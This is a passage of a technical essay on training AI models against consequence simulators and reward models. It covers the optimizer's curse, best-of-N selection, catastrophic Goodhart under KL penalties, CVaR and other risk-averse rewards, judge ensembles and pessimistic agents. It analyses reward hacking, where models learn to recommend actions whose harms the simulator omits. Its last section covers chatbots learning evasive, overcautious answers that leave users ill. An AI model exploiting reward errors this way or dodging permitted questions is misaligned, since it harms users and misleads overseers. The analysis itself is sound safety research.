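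The next table shows this with four invented variants of action A. Each has a 99.8% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000, so its expected value is −1.002. Action B always gains 0.5.

| Action | Simulator's probability of the loss | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4% | −3.004 | −1.002 |
| A2 | 0.3% | −2.003 | −1.002 |
| A3 | 0.1% | −0.001 | −1.002 |
| A4 | 0 (loss missing) | +1.000 | −1.002 |
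| B | 0 (correct) | +0.500 | +0.500 |

This simulator is unbiased on average. Its four probabilities for the variants of A average 0.2%, and their scores average −1.002, both exactly right. But it gives the highest score to A4, the one action whose loss it omitted, and choosing A4 leaves the user about 1.5 units worse off than choosing B.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their simplest example in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so that is the average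 shortfall. With ten such options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

The proof takes one line:

estimate of pick − value of pick ≥ estimate of best − value of best

The pick is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The pick's estimate is therefore at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's. When the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the pick's error averages zero or more.

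The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, that paper put the average disappointment at 0.22. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54, although the decision maker still picks the best option 73% of the time.

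Errors that all the options share do less damage. If a simulator omits the same lawsuit risk from its forecast for every loan, it makes all the loans look too good by the same amount and still ranks them correctly. But it may wrongly favor lending over not lending.

### Searching through more candidates

With normally distributed errors, the disappointment grows slowly as the number of options increases. But an omitted loss is a large, rare error, so a short search usually misses it and a long one almost always finds it. Suppose 99% of the candidate actions are like B, and 1% are like A with the loss missing from the forecast.

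| Candidates compared | Chance that the pick is an action like A | Average score of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.548 | 0.356 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.817 | −0.452 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.000 | −1.002 |

The score keeps rising while the true value falls. Developers call this kind of search best-of-N selection: a model writes N answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general limit on the damage. If a reward model goes wrong only on the highest-scoring share δ of answers, the average loss in true value is at most

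(highest true value − lowest true value) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

This effect stays small until N approaches 1/δ. In the table, where δ is 1%, most of the damage appears between 10 and 100 candidates. A developer who tested the search with 10 candidates and then deployed it with 1,000 would have seen little of the damage in testing.

Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six combinations, all involving coding tasks, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, picking the top-scoring answer of 32 instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. These failures were uncommon, which is reassuring about ordinary reward models. But a pool of 32 answers will usually miss a fault that affects one answer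 in 1,000, and the test counts all wrong programs equally, however severe their consequences would be.

A reward model can rank answers well on average and still give its highest scores to bad answers if its scores for bad answers vary more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers were often more spread out. In the invented example below, scores for good and bad answers each follow a bell curve, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for good answers, and an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for bad ones.

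| Score higher than | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 2.3% |

If good and bad answers are equally common, bad ones outnumber good ones about 17 to 1 among those scoring above 4. A consequence simulator could easily have this fault, because its scores for a safe action like B may hardly vary, while its scores for the variants of A range from −3 to +1 depending on the probability it assigns to the loss.

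### Light and heavy tails

How much a long search can go wrong depends on how often very large errors occur. Under a light-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a level x falls at least exponentially as x grows. Under a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly than any exponential:

e^(sx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0

If a light tail has P(X > x) = e^(−x) and a heavy one has P(X > x) = 1/x³, the chance of exceeding 10 is 0.0045% for the light tail and 0.1% for the heavy one. The chance of exceeding 100 is about 4 in 10⁴⁴ for the light tail, which is effectively zero, but one in a million for the heavy one.

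In reinforcement learning, the usual protection against errors in the reward is the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its starting version. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(answer) × ln(P(answer) / Q(answer))

Here Q is the starting model's probability of giving an answer and P is the trained model's. A model's policy is the full set of these probabilities. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is reliable for the kinds of answers the starting model gives, staying close to that model should keep the errors small.

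Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection can fail. They write the reward as the sum of the true utility and an error. If the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite average, they show how to construct a policy with arbitrarily high reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

1. Choose a high reward t and separate the answers that earn more than t from the rest.
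2. Raise the total probability of the answers above t to c/t, where c is a fixed number, and scale down the rest. Within each group, keep the relative probabilities as they were.
3. Each answer in the top group earns more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1 / P(reward > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

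The next table applies the construction to the two example tails with c = 10. The average reward rises by about 15 in every heavy-tailed case and by about 10 in every light-tailed one.

| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the tail is heavy, the policy can get its extra reward from rarer and more extreme answers with almost no penalty, but when the tail is light, the penalty never falls.

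The extra reward may come with no extra utility. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero. If utility is light-tailed and only the errors make the reward heavy-tailed, the policy gets an enormous reward while its utility stays about the same. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

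They also find that if utility and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the utility of the best policy without limit. Gui and colleagues find that the error's tail also matters for best-of-N selection when utility is bounded. With independent normal errors, the selected answer approaches the best possible one as N grows, but with heavy-tailed errors, selection eventually does no better than picking at random.

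The theorem proves that catastrophic policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could allow utility to rise too.

### Measured tails and training runs

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards were heavy-tailed, using two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B. Starling's rewards looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and so did the Pythia model's on random strings of text. Starling's rewards for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that Starling would reward unusually highly. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A policy could not exploit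 rewards of this kind in the way the theorem describes.

Newer measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows two examples, each with 5,000 rewards from the more recent reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. In both, the upper tail closely follows a bell curve with its end cut off. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

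Tail measurements are easy to get wrong, though. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tails of toxicity scores for text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to make the tail much heavier, but the difference almost vanished with 30,000 prompts. Scores limited to the range from 0 to 1 also looked heavy-tailed until Zhou converted them to log odds. The term "heavy tail" also doesn't always refer to the property in the theorem. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales rewards from 0 to 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1.

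A light tail may also become heavier during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, with the usual KL penalty, to find text that fooled a Skywork reward model. The rewards became heavier-tailed than a bell curve. The score from a second reward model, not used in training, rose at first and then fell while the first model's reward kept climbing. The setup was artificial because the reward model was given only the answer, without the question.

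In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the tail heavy. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which exaggerates high scores without changing the order of the answers. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model again rose and then collapsed. A different penalty, which rises more steeply when any one answer becomes far more likely than before, prevented the collapse. These training runs behaved much as the theory predicts. But both experiments used another reward model's score in place of the answers' true quality, so neither measured harm to anyone.

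### A bounded reward and an unbounded loss

The theorem of Kwa and colleagues doesn't apply directly to a consequence simulator, because the simulator's reward often has an upper limit. A probability of success can't exceed 1, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a training signal that always lies between 0 and 1. In the example of actions A and B, omitting the loss raises A's score only to +1. The extreme values are in the true outcomes, which the reward doesn't reflect.

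Bounding the reward can even cause neglect when the forecast is right. Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to care about huge gains or losses. Suppose a simulator correctly gives the loss in action A a 0.2% chance, but the developer counts any loss beyond 1 unit as exactly 1. Then A is worth

0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × (−1) = 0.996

and beats B. The cap has to allow losses of at least 249 units before B wins.

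A direct calculation shows how little protection the KL penalty gives against a missed harm. Suppose the starting model recommends a disastrous action once in a million answers. The action always loses 1,000 units, but the simulator doesn't flag it. If training raises its probability from q = 0.000001 to p = 0.01 and scales the other answers down evenly, the divergence is

KL = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

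= 0.0921 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.082 nats

That is a small change, less than half the roughly 0.19 nats that come from always taking the better-scored of two answers. Yet the new policy loses an average of 10 units per decision because it takes the disastrous action 1% of the time.

Whether training would favor the unflagged action depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes reward minus β × KL gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose the unflagged action scores 1 and every other answer scores 0.5.

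| β | Share of decisions that take the unflagged action | KL | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats | 0.15 |
| 0.0542 | 1.0% | 0.08 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 21% | 2.4 | 212 |
| 0.03 | 95% | 13 | 945 |

In the second row, the policy gives up 10 units of true value for an extra 0.005 units of reward. This happens without a heavy-tailed reward, since every score is either 0.5 or 1. The penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, regardless of how much harm the change does. So a penalty that seems adequate in tests could allow very large losses after a modest reduction in β.

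This calculation describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that the model produces during training, and a one-in-a-million answer has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100,000 answers. But if the model can recommend a thousand different disastrous actions that the simulator fails to flag, each once in a million answers, it will recommend one of them about once in every thousand answers.

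The danger is greater when the action is common and only its harm is rare. Suppose the starting model recommends action A in 10% of its answers and B in the rest, and the simulator omits A's loss. With a penalty weight β of about 0.23, the policy that scores best recommends A half the time, which makes users about 0.6 units worse off per decision. The same penalty would keep the one-in-a-million action below 0.001%. Training would sample A often, and A's outcome would match the simulator's forecast 499 times out of 500.

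### Errors that don't depend on the advice

In hindsight simulation, a rater sees a simulated outcome before judging a chatbot's advice. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to distort the facts, because the simulator's errors don't depend on the chatbot's words. This argument is correct but incomplete.

But the advice still determines which action the user takes, and the simulator's error differs from one action to another. Write V(a) for the true value of action a, e(a) for the simulator's error about it, and a(w) for the action that a user takes after hearing advice w. The chatbot then trains on

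reward = V(a(w)) + e(a(w))

Independence in Liang and colleagues' sense means that e(a) stays the same however the chatbot describes a. The chatbot can still earn more reward by recommending an action with a large e(a). For example, it could truthfully tell the user that A gains 1 unit nearly every time. If the simulator omits A's loss, recommending A earns 1 and recommending B earns 0.5, so the chatbot learns to recommend A without distorting anything.

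The reassuring theorem of Kwa and colleagues assumes a different kind of independence, between the size of the error and the true value of the action. Omitted harms violate this assumption because the error equals the expected loss that the simulator missed. For actions that gain 1 unit when nothing goes wrong, omitting a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000 produces an error of about 2, and omitting a 5% chance produces an error of about 50. The simulator scores both actions at 1, although their true expected values are about −1 and −49.

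Selecting for high reward can also fail when the reward is right on average at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues construct an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level, but occur only on middling answers. Selecting for ever higher reward then produces no gain in utility, because the highest rewards go to middling answers whose errors happened to raise their reward.

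Liang and colleagues prove a guarantee for hindsight, but it only limits the effect of stopping a simulation early, before all the consequences have arrived. It does not cover a simulator that predicts the wrong consequences. The limit is also proportional to the range of possible rewards, so the guarantee becomes about 500 times weaker if the worst outcome is −1,000 instead of −1.

In their experiments, replacing the large simulator with the small chatbot's own model lowered true utility slightly but raised satisfaction from 0.41 to 0.49. This could mean the chatbot learned to exploit the weaker simulator's mistakes, but the drop in utility is small enough to be due to chance. Utility was far higher with either simulator than after training on immediate ratings, so a flawed simulator can still be a large improvement when the main problem is a chatbot that misleads its users.

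When language models were trained in Liang and colleagues' marketplace and in Zhang and colleagues' tests with heavy-tailed rewards, their rewards rose while an independent measure of quality fell. The claim that training on a simulator's verdict selects for rare omitted harms is still only a derivation, since none of these experiments included a rare severe loss. Researchers could test it in the marketplace with little extra work. They could give some of the cheaper televisions a one-in-500 chance of catching fire, count a fire as a loss of 1,000, and leave fires out of the world model. They could then measure whether the chatbot recommends those televisions more often after training than before.

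## Cautious ways to turn uncertain predictions into a reward

A developer who trains a model on forecasts must reduce each forecast to one number. If that number is the expected value, action A earns a higher reward than action B when the forecast puts the chance of A's loss below about 0.05%. A cautious rule gives bad outcomes extra weight, so a forecast would have to understate a harm by more before the wrong action earned the higher reward.

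Caution can apply to the outcomes within one forecast, such as A's 0.2% chance of losing 1,000 units. It can also apply to several judges' scores for the same action, with a lower reward when the judges disagree.

### Weighting the bad outcomes in a forecast

One rule subtracts a multiple of the spread from the mean. A's outcomes have a standard deviation of about 44.7, so subtracting one standard deviation lowers A's value from −1.0 to −45.7. The rule penalizes good surprises as heavily as bad ones. A gamble that usually loses 1 unit but has a 0.2% chance of winning 1,000 has the same standard deviation as A and scores −43.7.

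Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst given share of outcomes, depends only on the bad end. In the worst 1% of A's outcomes, the loss makes up one fifth and the ordinary gain makes up the rest:

0.2 × (−1,000) + 0.8 × 1 = −199.2

A third rule, the entropic risk measure, weights outcomes exponentially. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it from a person whose satisfaction rises ever more slowly with gains and falls ever more steeply with losses. The measure is the certain amount that this person would find as good as the gamble X:

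−(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(−θX))

A larger θ means more caution. When θ is 0.01, A's value is about −381.

A developer can also score an action by its worst listed outcome or reject any action whose chance of serious harm exceeds a fixed limit. The next table applies each rule to three forecasts of A. B always scores 0.5 because its result is certain.

| Rule | Loss at 0.2% (correct) | Loss at 0.02% | Loss omitted |
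|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −1.0 | +0.8 | +1 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −45.7 | −13.4 | +1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −199 | −19 | +1 |
| Entropic risk measure, θ = 0.01 | −381 | −169 | +1 |
| Worst listed outcome | −1,000 | −1,000 | +1 |
| Limit of 0.1% on the chance of loss | rejected | accepted | accepted |

When the forecast is ten times too low, the expected value favors A, but four of the cautious rules still favor B. The 0.1% limit fails because the mistaken forecast falls below it. When the forecast omits the loss, every rule favors A.

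With CVaR, averaging over the worst 1% of outcomes has the same effect on an action with one rare loss as multiplying the loss's probability by 100. The tipping point between A and B falls from about 0.05% to 0.0005%, so a simulator could understate the true risk by a factor of almost 400 and B would still score higher. But multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero, so caution can't correct for a loss the simulator omitted entirely. Among the four variants of A in the optimizer's curse example, CVaR still gives the highest score to the one whose loss the simulator omitted.

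The calculation should use stated probabilities rather than a small set of rollouts. The worst 1% of 100 rollouts is a single rollout, so A's estimated CVaR is either +1 or −1,000, depending on whether any rollout includes the loss.

### How much caution is too much

Multiplying every small risk by 100 also rules out good actions. If A's loss really had a 0.01% chance, A would be worth about 0.90 on average. Its CVaR would be −9, so the rule would choose B and give up 0.4 units on average. A model trained this way could become unwilling to recommend anything with a small chance of serious harm, including most surgery and travel.

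*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses a compromise for image generators that would also work here:

(1 − λ) × mean + λ × CVaR

When λ is 0.1 and CVaR covers the worst 1% of outcomes, the blend multiplies A's risk by 10.9. With these settings, the three rules stop accepting A at very different levels of forecast risk.

| Rule | Highest chance of losing 1,000 at which A beats B |
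|---|---|
| Expected value | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Blend with λ = 0.1 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | about 1 in 200,000 |

If the only purpose of caution is to correct the simulator, the right amount depends on how far off its forecasts are. If rare harms happen ten times as often as the simulator predicts, the correction needs a multiplier of about ten, which is roughly what the blend provides. A multiplier of 100 would overcorrect. Someone who could not survive the loss would have reason to be cautious even if the forecasts were perfect.

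### Exponential weights and vast harms

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows how the entropic measure connects several of these rules. The measure approaches the mean as θ approaches zero and the worst outcome as θ grows. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus θ/2 times the variance.

That last shortcut works poorly for rare disasters. With θ at 0.01, it gives A a value of −11 instead of −381. With θ at 1, it gives about −1,001, which is worse than any possible outcome. The entropic measure also depends on the units, whereas CVaR scales with them. If a developer records the same outcomes in units a tenth of the size and keeps θ at 0.01, A's entropic value goes from −381 to −938 in the original units. When uncertainty about the reward is heavy-tailed, the average of the exponentials becomes unstable, so Hahami and colleagues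 suggest CVaR as a more robust alternative.

Exponential weights also strengthen an old objection to expected-value reasoning, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that a tiny probability of a vast harm can dominate every choice. Suppose a simulator gives an action a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion units, and otherwise a gain of 1. The expected value is about −1,000. CVaR over the worst 1% is about −100,000. The entropic measure with θ at 0.01 comes within about 2,000 units of the full trillion-unit loss, as though the disaster were nearly certain.

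A limit on the probability of harm avoids this problem only because it ignores how large the harm is. Capping losses also helps, if the cap is high enough that serious harms still count heavily. The alternative action may also carry a similar remote risk, and equal risks cancel in an expected-value comparison. But a simulator can't reliably distinguish a risk of one in a billion from a risk of two in a billion, and checking either figure would take billions of cases. It seems wiser to leave such remote harms out of the reward and have people review the plans that could cause them.

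### A floor under every risk

Since multiplying cannot repair a zero, a developer might refuse to accept zeros. If 100 rollouts contain no loss, the true rate in the simulator could still be about 3%, by the same rule that called for 1,500 cases to catch a 0.2% loss. A cautious developer could use 3% as the forecast. Action A is then worth

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−1,000) ≈ −29

This catches the omitted loss, but it would give a similar score to almost any action for which someone can imagine a disaster, so doing nothing would nearly always score highest. Applying the floor to B as well doesn't help, because B would then be worth about −29.5 and A would come out ahead again.

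The floor also shrinks as the developer runs more rollouts. After about 6,000 harmless ones, the upper bound falls to 0.05%, and A can score higher than B even if the developer has exempted B from the floor. If the simulator never produces the loss, every rollout will be harmless, so the developer can reach 6,000 just by running more.

A floor based on real cases doesn't have this fault, because if 6,000 comparable loans have ended without a lawsuit, that is evidence about how often lawsuits happen. With only 100 comparable loans, the 3% bound accurately reflects how little anyone knows, although a developer would usually do better to start from the rate in a broader group of loans.

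### Asking several judges

Using several judges can make up for an omission if at least one of them names the harm. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining scores from an ensemble of five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The next table applies these rules to A, subtracting half the variance in the third. Judges that name the loss give it the correct 0.2%, and the others omit it.

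| Judges who name the loss | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| One of five | +0.60 | +0.28 | −1.00 |
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The mean and the two cautious rules all rank A above B when no judge dissents. If one judge dissents, the two cautious rules rank B higher, while the mean still ranks A higher.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model stood in for human preferences and labeled the training data for the smaller ones. The five small models differed only in their random seeds. When a program picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final score by up to about 30% over a single small model, or about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the two cautious rules, the score showed no sign of the decline that usually follows heavy selection. With the mean,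 it did decline when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented the decline only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened its results.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five base language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. Reward models built from the same base model tended to overrate the same answers. Summaries chosen by an ensemble beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time when the ensemble's members had different base models, and 87.3% of the time when they shared one. Summaries chosen by a single reward model did so 85.3% of the time.

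The minimum did worse than the other rules here, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. That makes sense for ordinary quality, because under the minimum one stray low score can give a good answer a low reward. The result is little evidence about how the rules handle rare severe harms, where the one low score may be the only correct one.

Even ensembles with different base models rewarded some of the same bad habits. As training went on, the share of an assistant's answers in list form rose from roughly 8%, the level in the human preference data, to about 50%. The ensemble could not discourage this because every member gave lists higher scores.

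### Judges that make the same mistakes

Current models from different companies also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth from the average correlation r between its members' errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The main panel had ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

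In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together, their votes were worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one unanimous error. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. People disagree on some of the items, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible answers, but Kohli found that the items' difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

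Neither study measured how often judges overlook the same harm. If the pattern carried over to overlooked harms, it would badly weaken the minimum rule. Nine independent judges who each missed a harm 20% of the time would all miss it about once in two million cases. If all nine instead missed the harm in the same 5% of dangerous plans, a search through 100 dangerous plans would almost certainly include at least one that every judge approved.

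Adding weaker but different judges may help. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Combining six leading models with five small ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one of the two datasets, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). But a judge that is often wrong in unusual ways could still be useful for finding harms, if a person or a stronger model checks what it flags.

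Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unfamiliarity instead of disagreement. They train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and they subtract those errors from the reward. On school mathematics problems, accuracy from picking the answer with the highest reward peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. This defense against bizarre answers that fool a reward model takes little compute. It would do much less about action A, because skipping an inspection or lending money to a brother is ordinary advice.

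### Training on the worst outputs

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) used CVaR in the training itself. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, they trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews in a positive tone. They began with all its outputs, so that it could learn from successes, then gradually dropped the high-scoring ones to concentrate on the worst. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −2.61 without fine-tuning. The text became slightly less fluent. Scores varied a good deal across three training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

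The amount of caution is fixed once such training ends. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model whose caution can be adjusted afterwards. The next table gives average harmlessness scores for the worst 20% and the worst 80% of outputs, with higher scores meaning safer outputs. All the models have 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

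| Model | Worst 20% of outputs | Worst 80% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| Untrained, with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst outputs without lowering the broader average. But the score measured only harmlessness, so it would not have shown a loss of helpfulness, which Liu and colleagues say excessive caution can cause. Prompting did poorly, which suggests that a developer can't get this effect just by asking a model to be careful.

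None of the training levels was near 1%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that simple CVaR training discards every sample outside the chosen share. At 1%, it would discard 99 of every 100 outputs.

These experiments also don't carry over directly to advice about risky actions, because both studies computed CVaR from the worst share of the model's own outputs, each with one score. If a chatbot always recommends A and always gets +1 because the forecast omits the loss, its CVaR is +1. Even with a correct forecast, an expected-value score would be −1.002 for every answer, so the CVaR would also be −1.002 instead of −199. To protect against rare consequences, a developer has to apply CVaR to the outcomes in each forecast before combining them into a single score.

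### Limits on harm

A limit on harm keeps it separate from benefit, so greater helpfulness cannot make up for exceeding the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, then maximizing helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness below a threshold. Chaudhary and colleagues object that very safe outputs can offset dangerous ones in an average. A limit on an action's average loss would have a similar weakness. Action A loses 2 units on average, the same as an action that loses 2 every time, so a limit of 3 would allow both.

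*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test on data kept out of training, and releases a model only if it passes with high confidence. To pass such a test with a 0.1% limit on the probability of harm, a model would need about 3,000 independent cases without harm. The test would also miss any kind of harm that the harmfulness model fails to detect.

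### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, offer a theoretical way to guard against harms that nobody has named. Their agent starts with a very large set of possible world models and updates their probabilities as it observes more.

1. It keeps the most probable world models until together they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%.
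2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of those models.
3. It picks the plan for which this lowest figure is highest.
4. It hands the decision to a mentor, such as a trusted person, if the mentor seems likely to do much better or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, the agent's collection of world models includes a copy of the true model in which reward drops to zero forever once the event occurs. The copy fits all observations so far as well as the true model does, so the evidence can't rule it out. If the agent considers enough models to cover a large enough share of its belief, the copy will be among them. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan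 or asks the mentor.

This handles omission, because the designers don't have to list the disasters. But the required pessimism can be extreme. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − s) / (c × w)

where s is the share of belief that the agent keeps, w is the probability it first gave the true world model, and c is the copy's probability relative to the truth. If c × w is one in a million, holding the chance of failure to 1% takes a share of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period of decisions by the mentor before the agent takes over could make w much larger in practice.

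The agent is also impossible to compute in general, and the proof assumes that the true world model is in the collection. That assumption may not hold for a consequence simulator that omits a harm. The guarantee covers only unprecedented events. Lawsuits between brothers have happened many times, so the theorem does not rule out the agent causing another one.

Pessimism this strong can stop an agent from acting at all. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They address this by letting the mentor act when the agent finds nothing safe to do. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and asks for help less and less often, but they can't say how long this takes. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be referring hard cases to a qualified person, which helps only if the user has access to one.

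### Advice that avoids the question

A chatbot under a cautious reward can avoid penalties more easily by saying very little. The safety check that scored best by blocking nearly all useful work was an extreme case. Eisenstein and colleagues found a milder one when they rewarded summaries for factual accuracy. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers, and every reward model in the ensemble scored them highly, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

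With advice, saying little can itself cause harm. Suppose someone asks whether to take a medicine that brings a benefit of 10 units but has a 0.01% chance of a reaction that costs 1,000. Without it, their illness will cost them 5 units. Taking the medicine is worth about 9.9 on average. Its CVaR over the worst 1% is

0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × 10 = −0.1

If the developer assumes that an evasive answer has no effect and scores it as zero, that answer scores 0.1 higher than the alternative, and the chatbot learns to give evasive answers that leave people ill.

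The mistake is scoring an unhelpful answer as zero, not using CVaR. A person who receives no useful answer still acts, and in this example they go without the medicine and lose 5 units. If the simulator forecasts that result too, recommending the medicine scores better even under the cautious rule, at −0.1 compared with −5. Hindsight simulation can already include this step, since the simulated customer decides what to do after the conversation ends. A developer who adds caution to the reward should apply that step to every answer, including refusals and suggestions to ask someone else.
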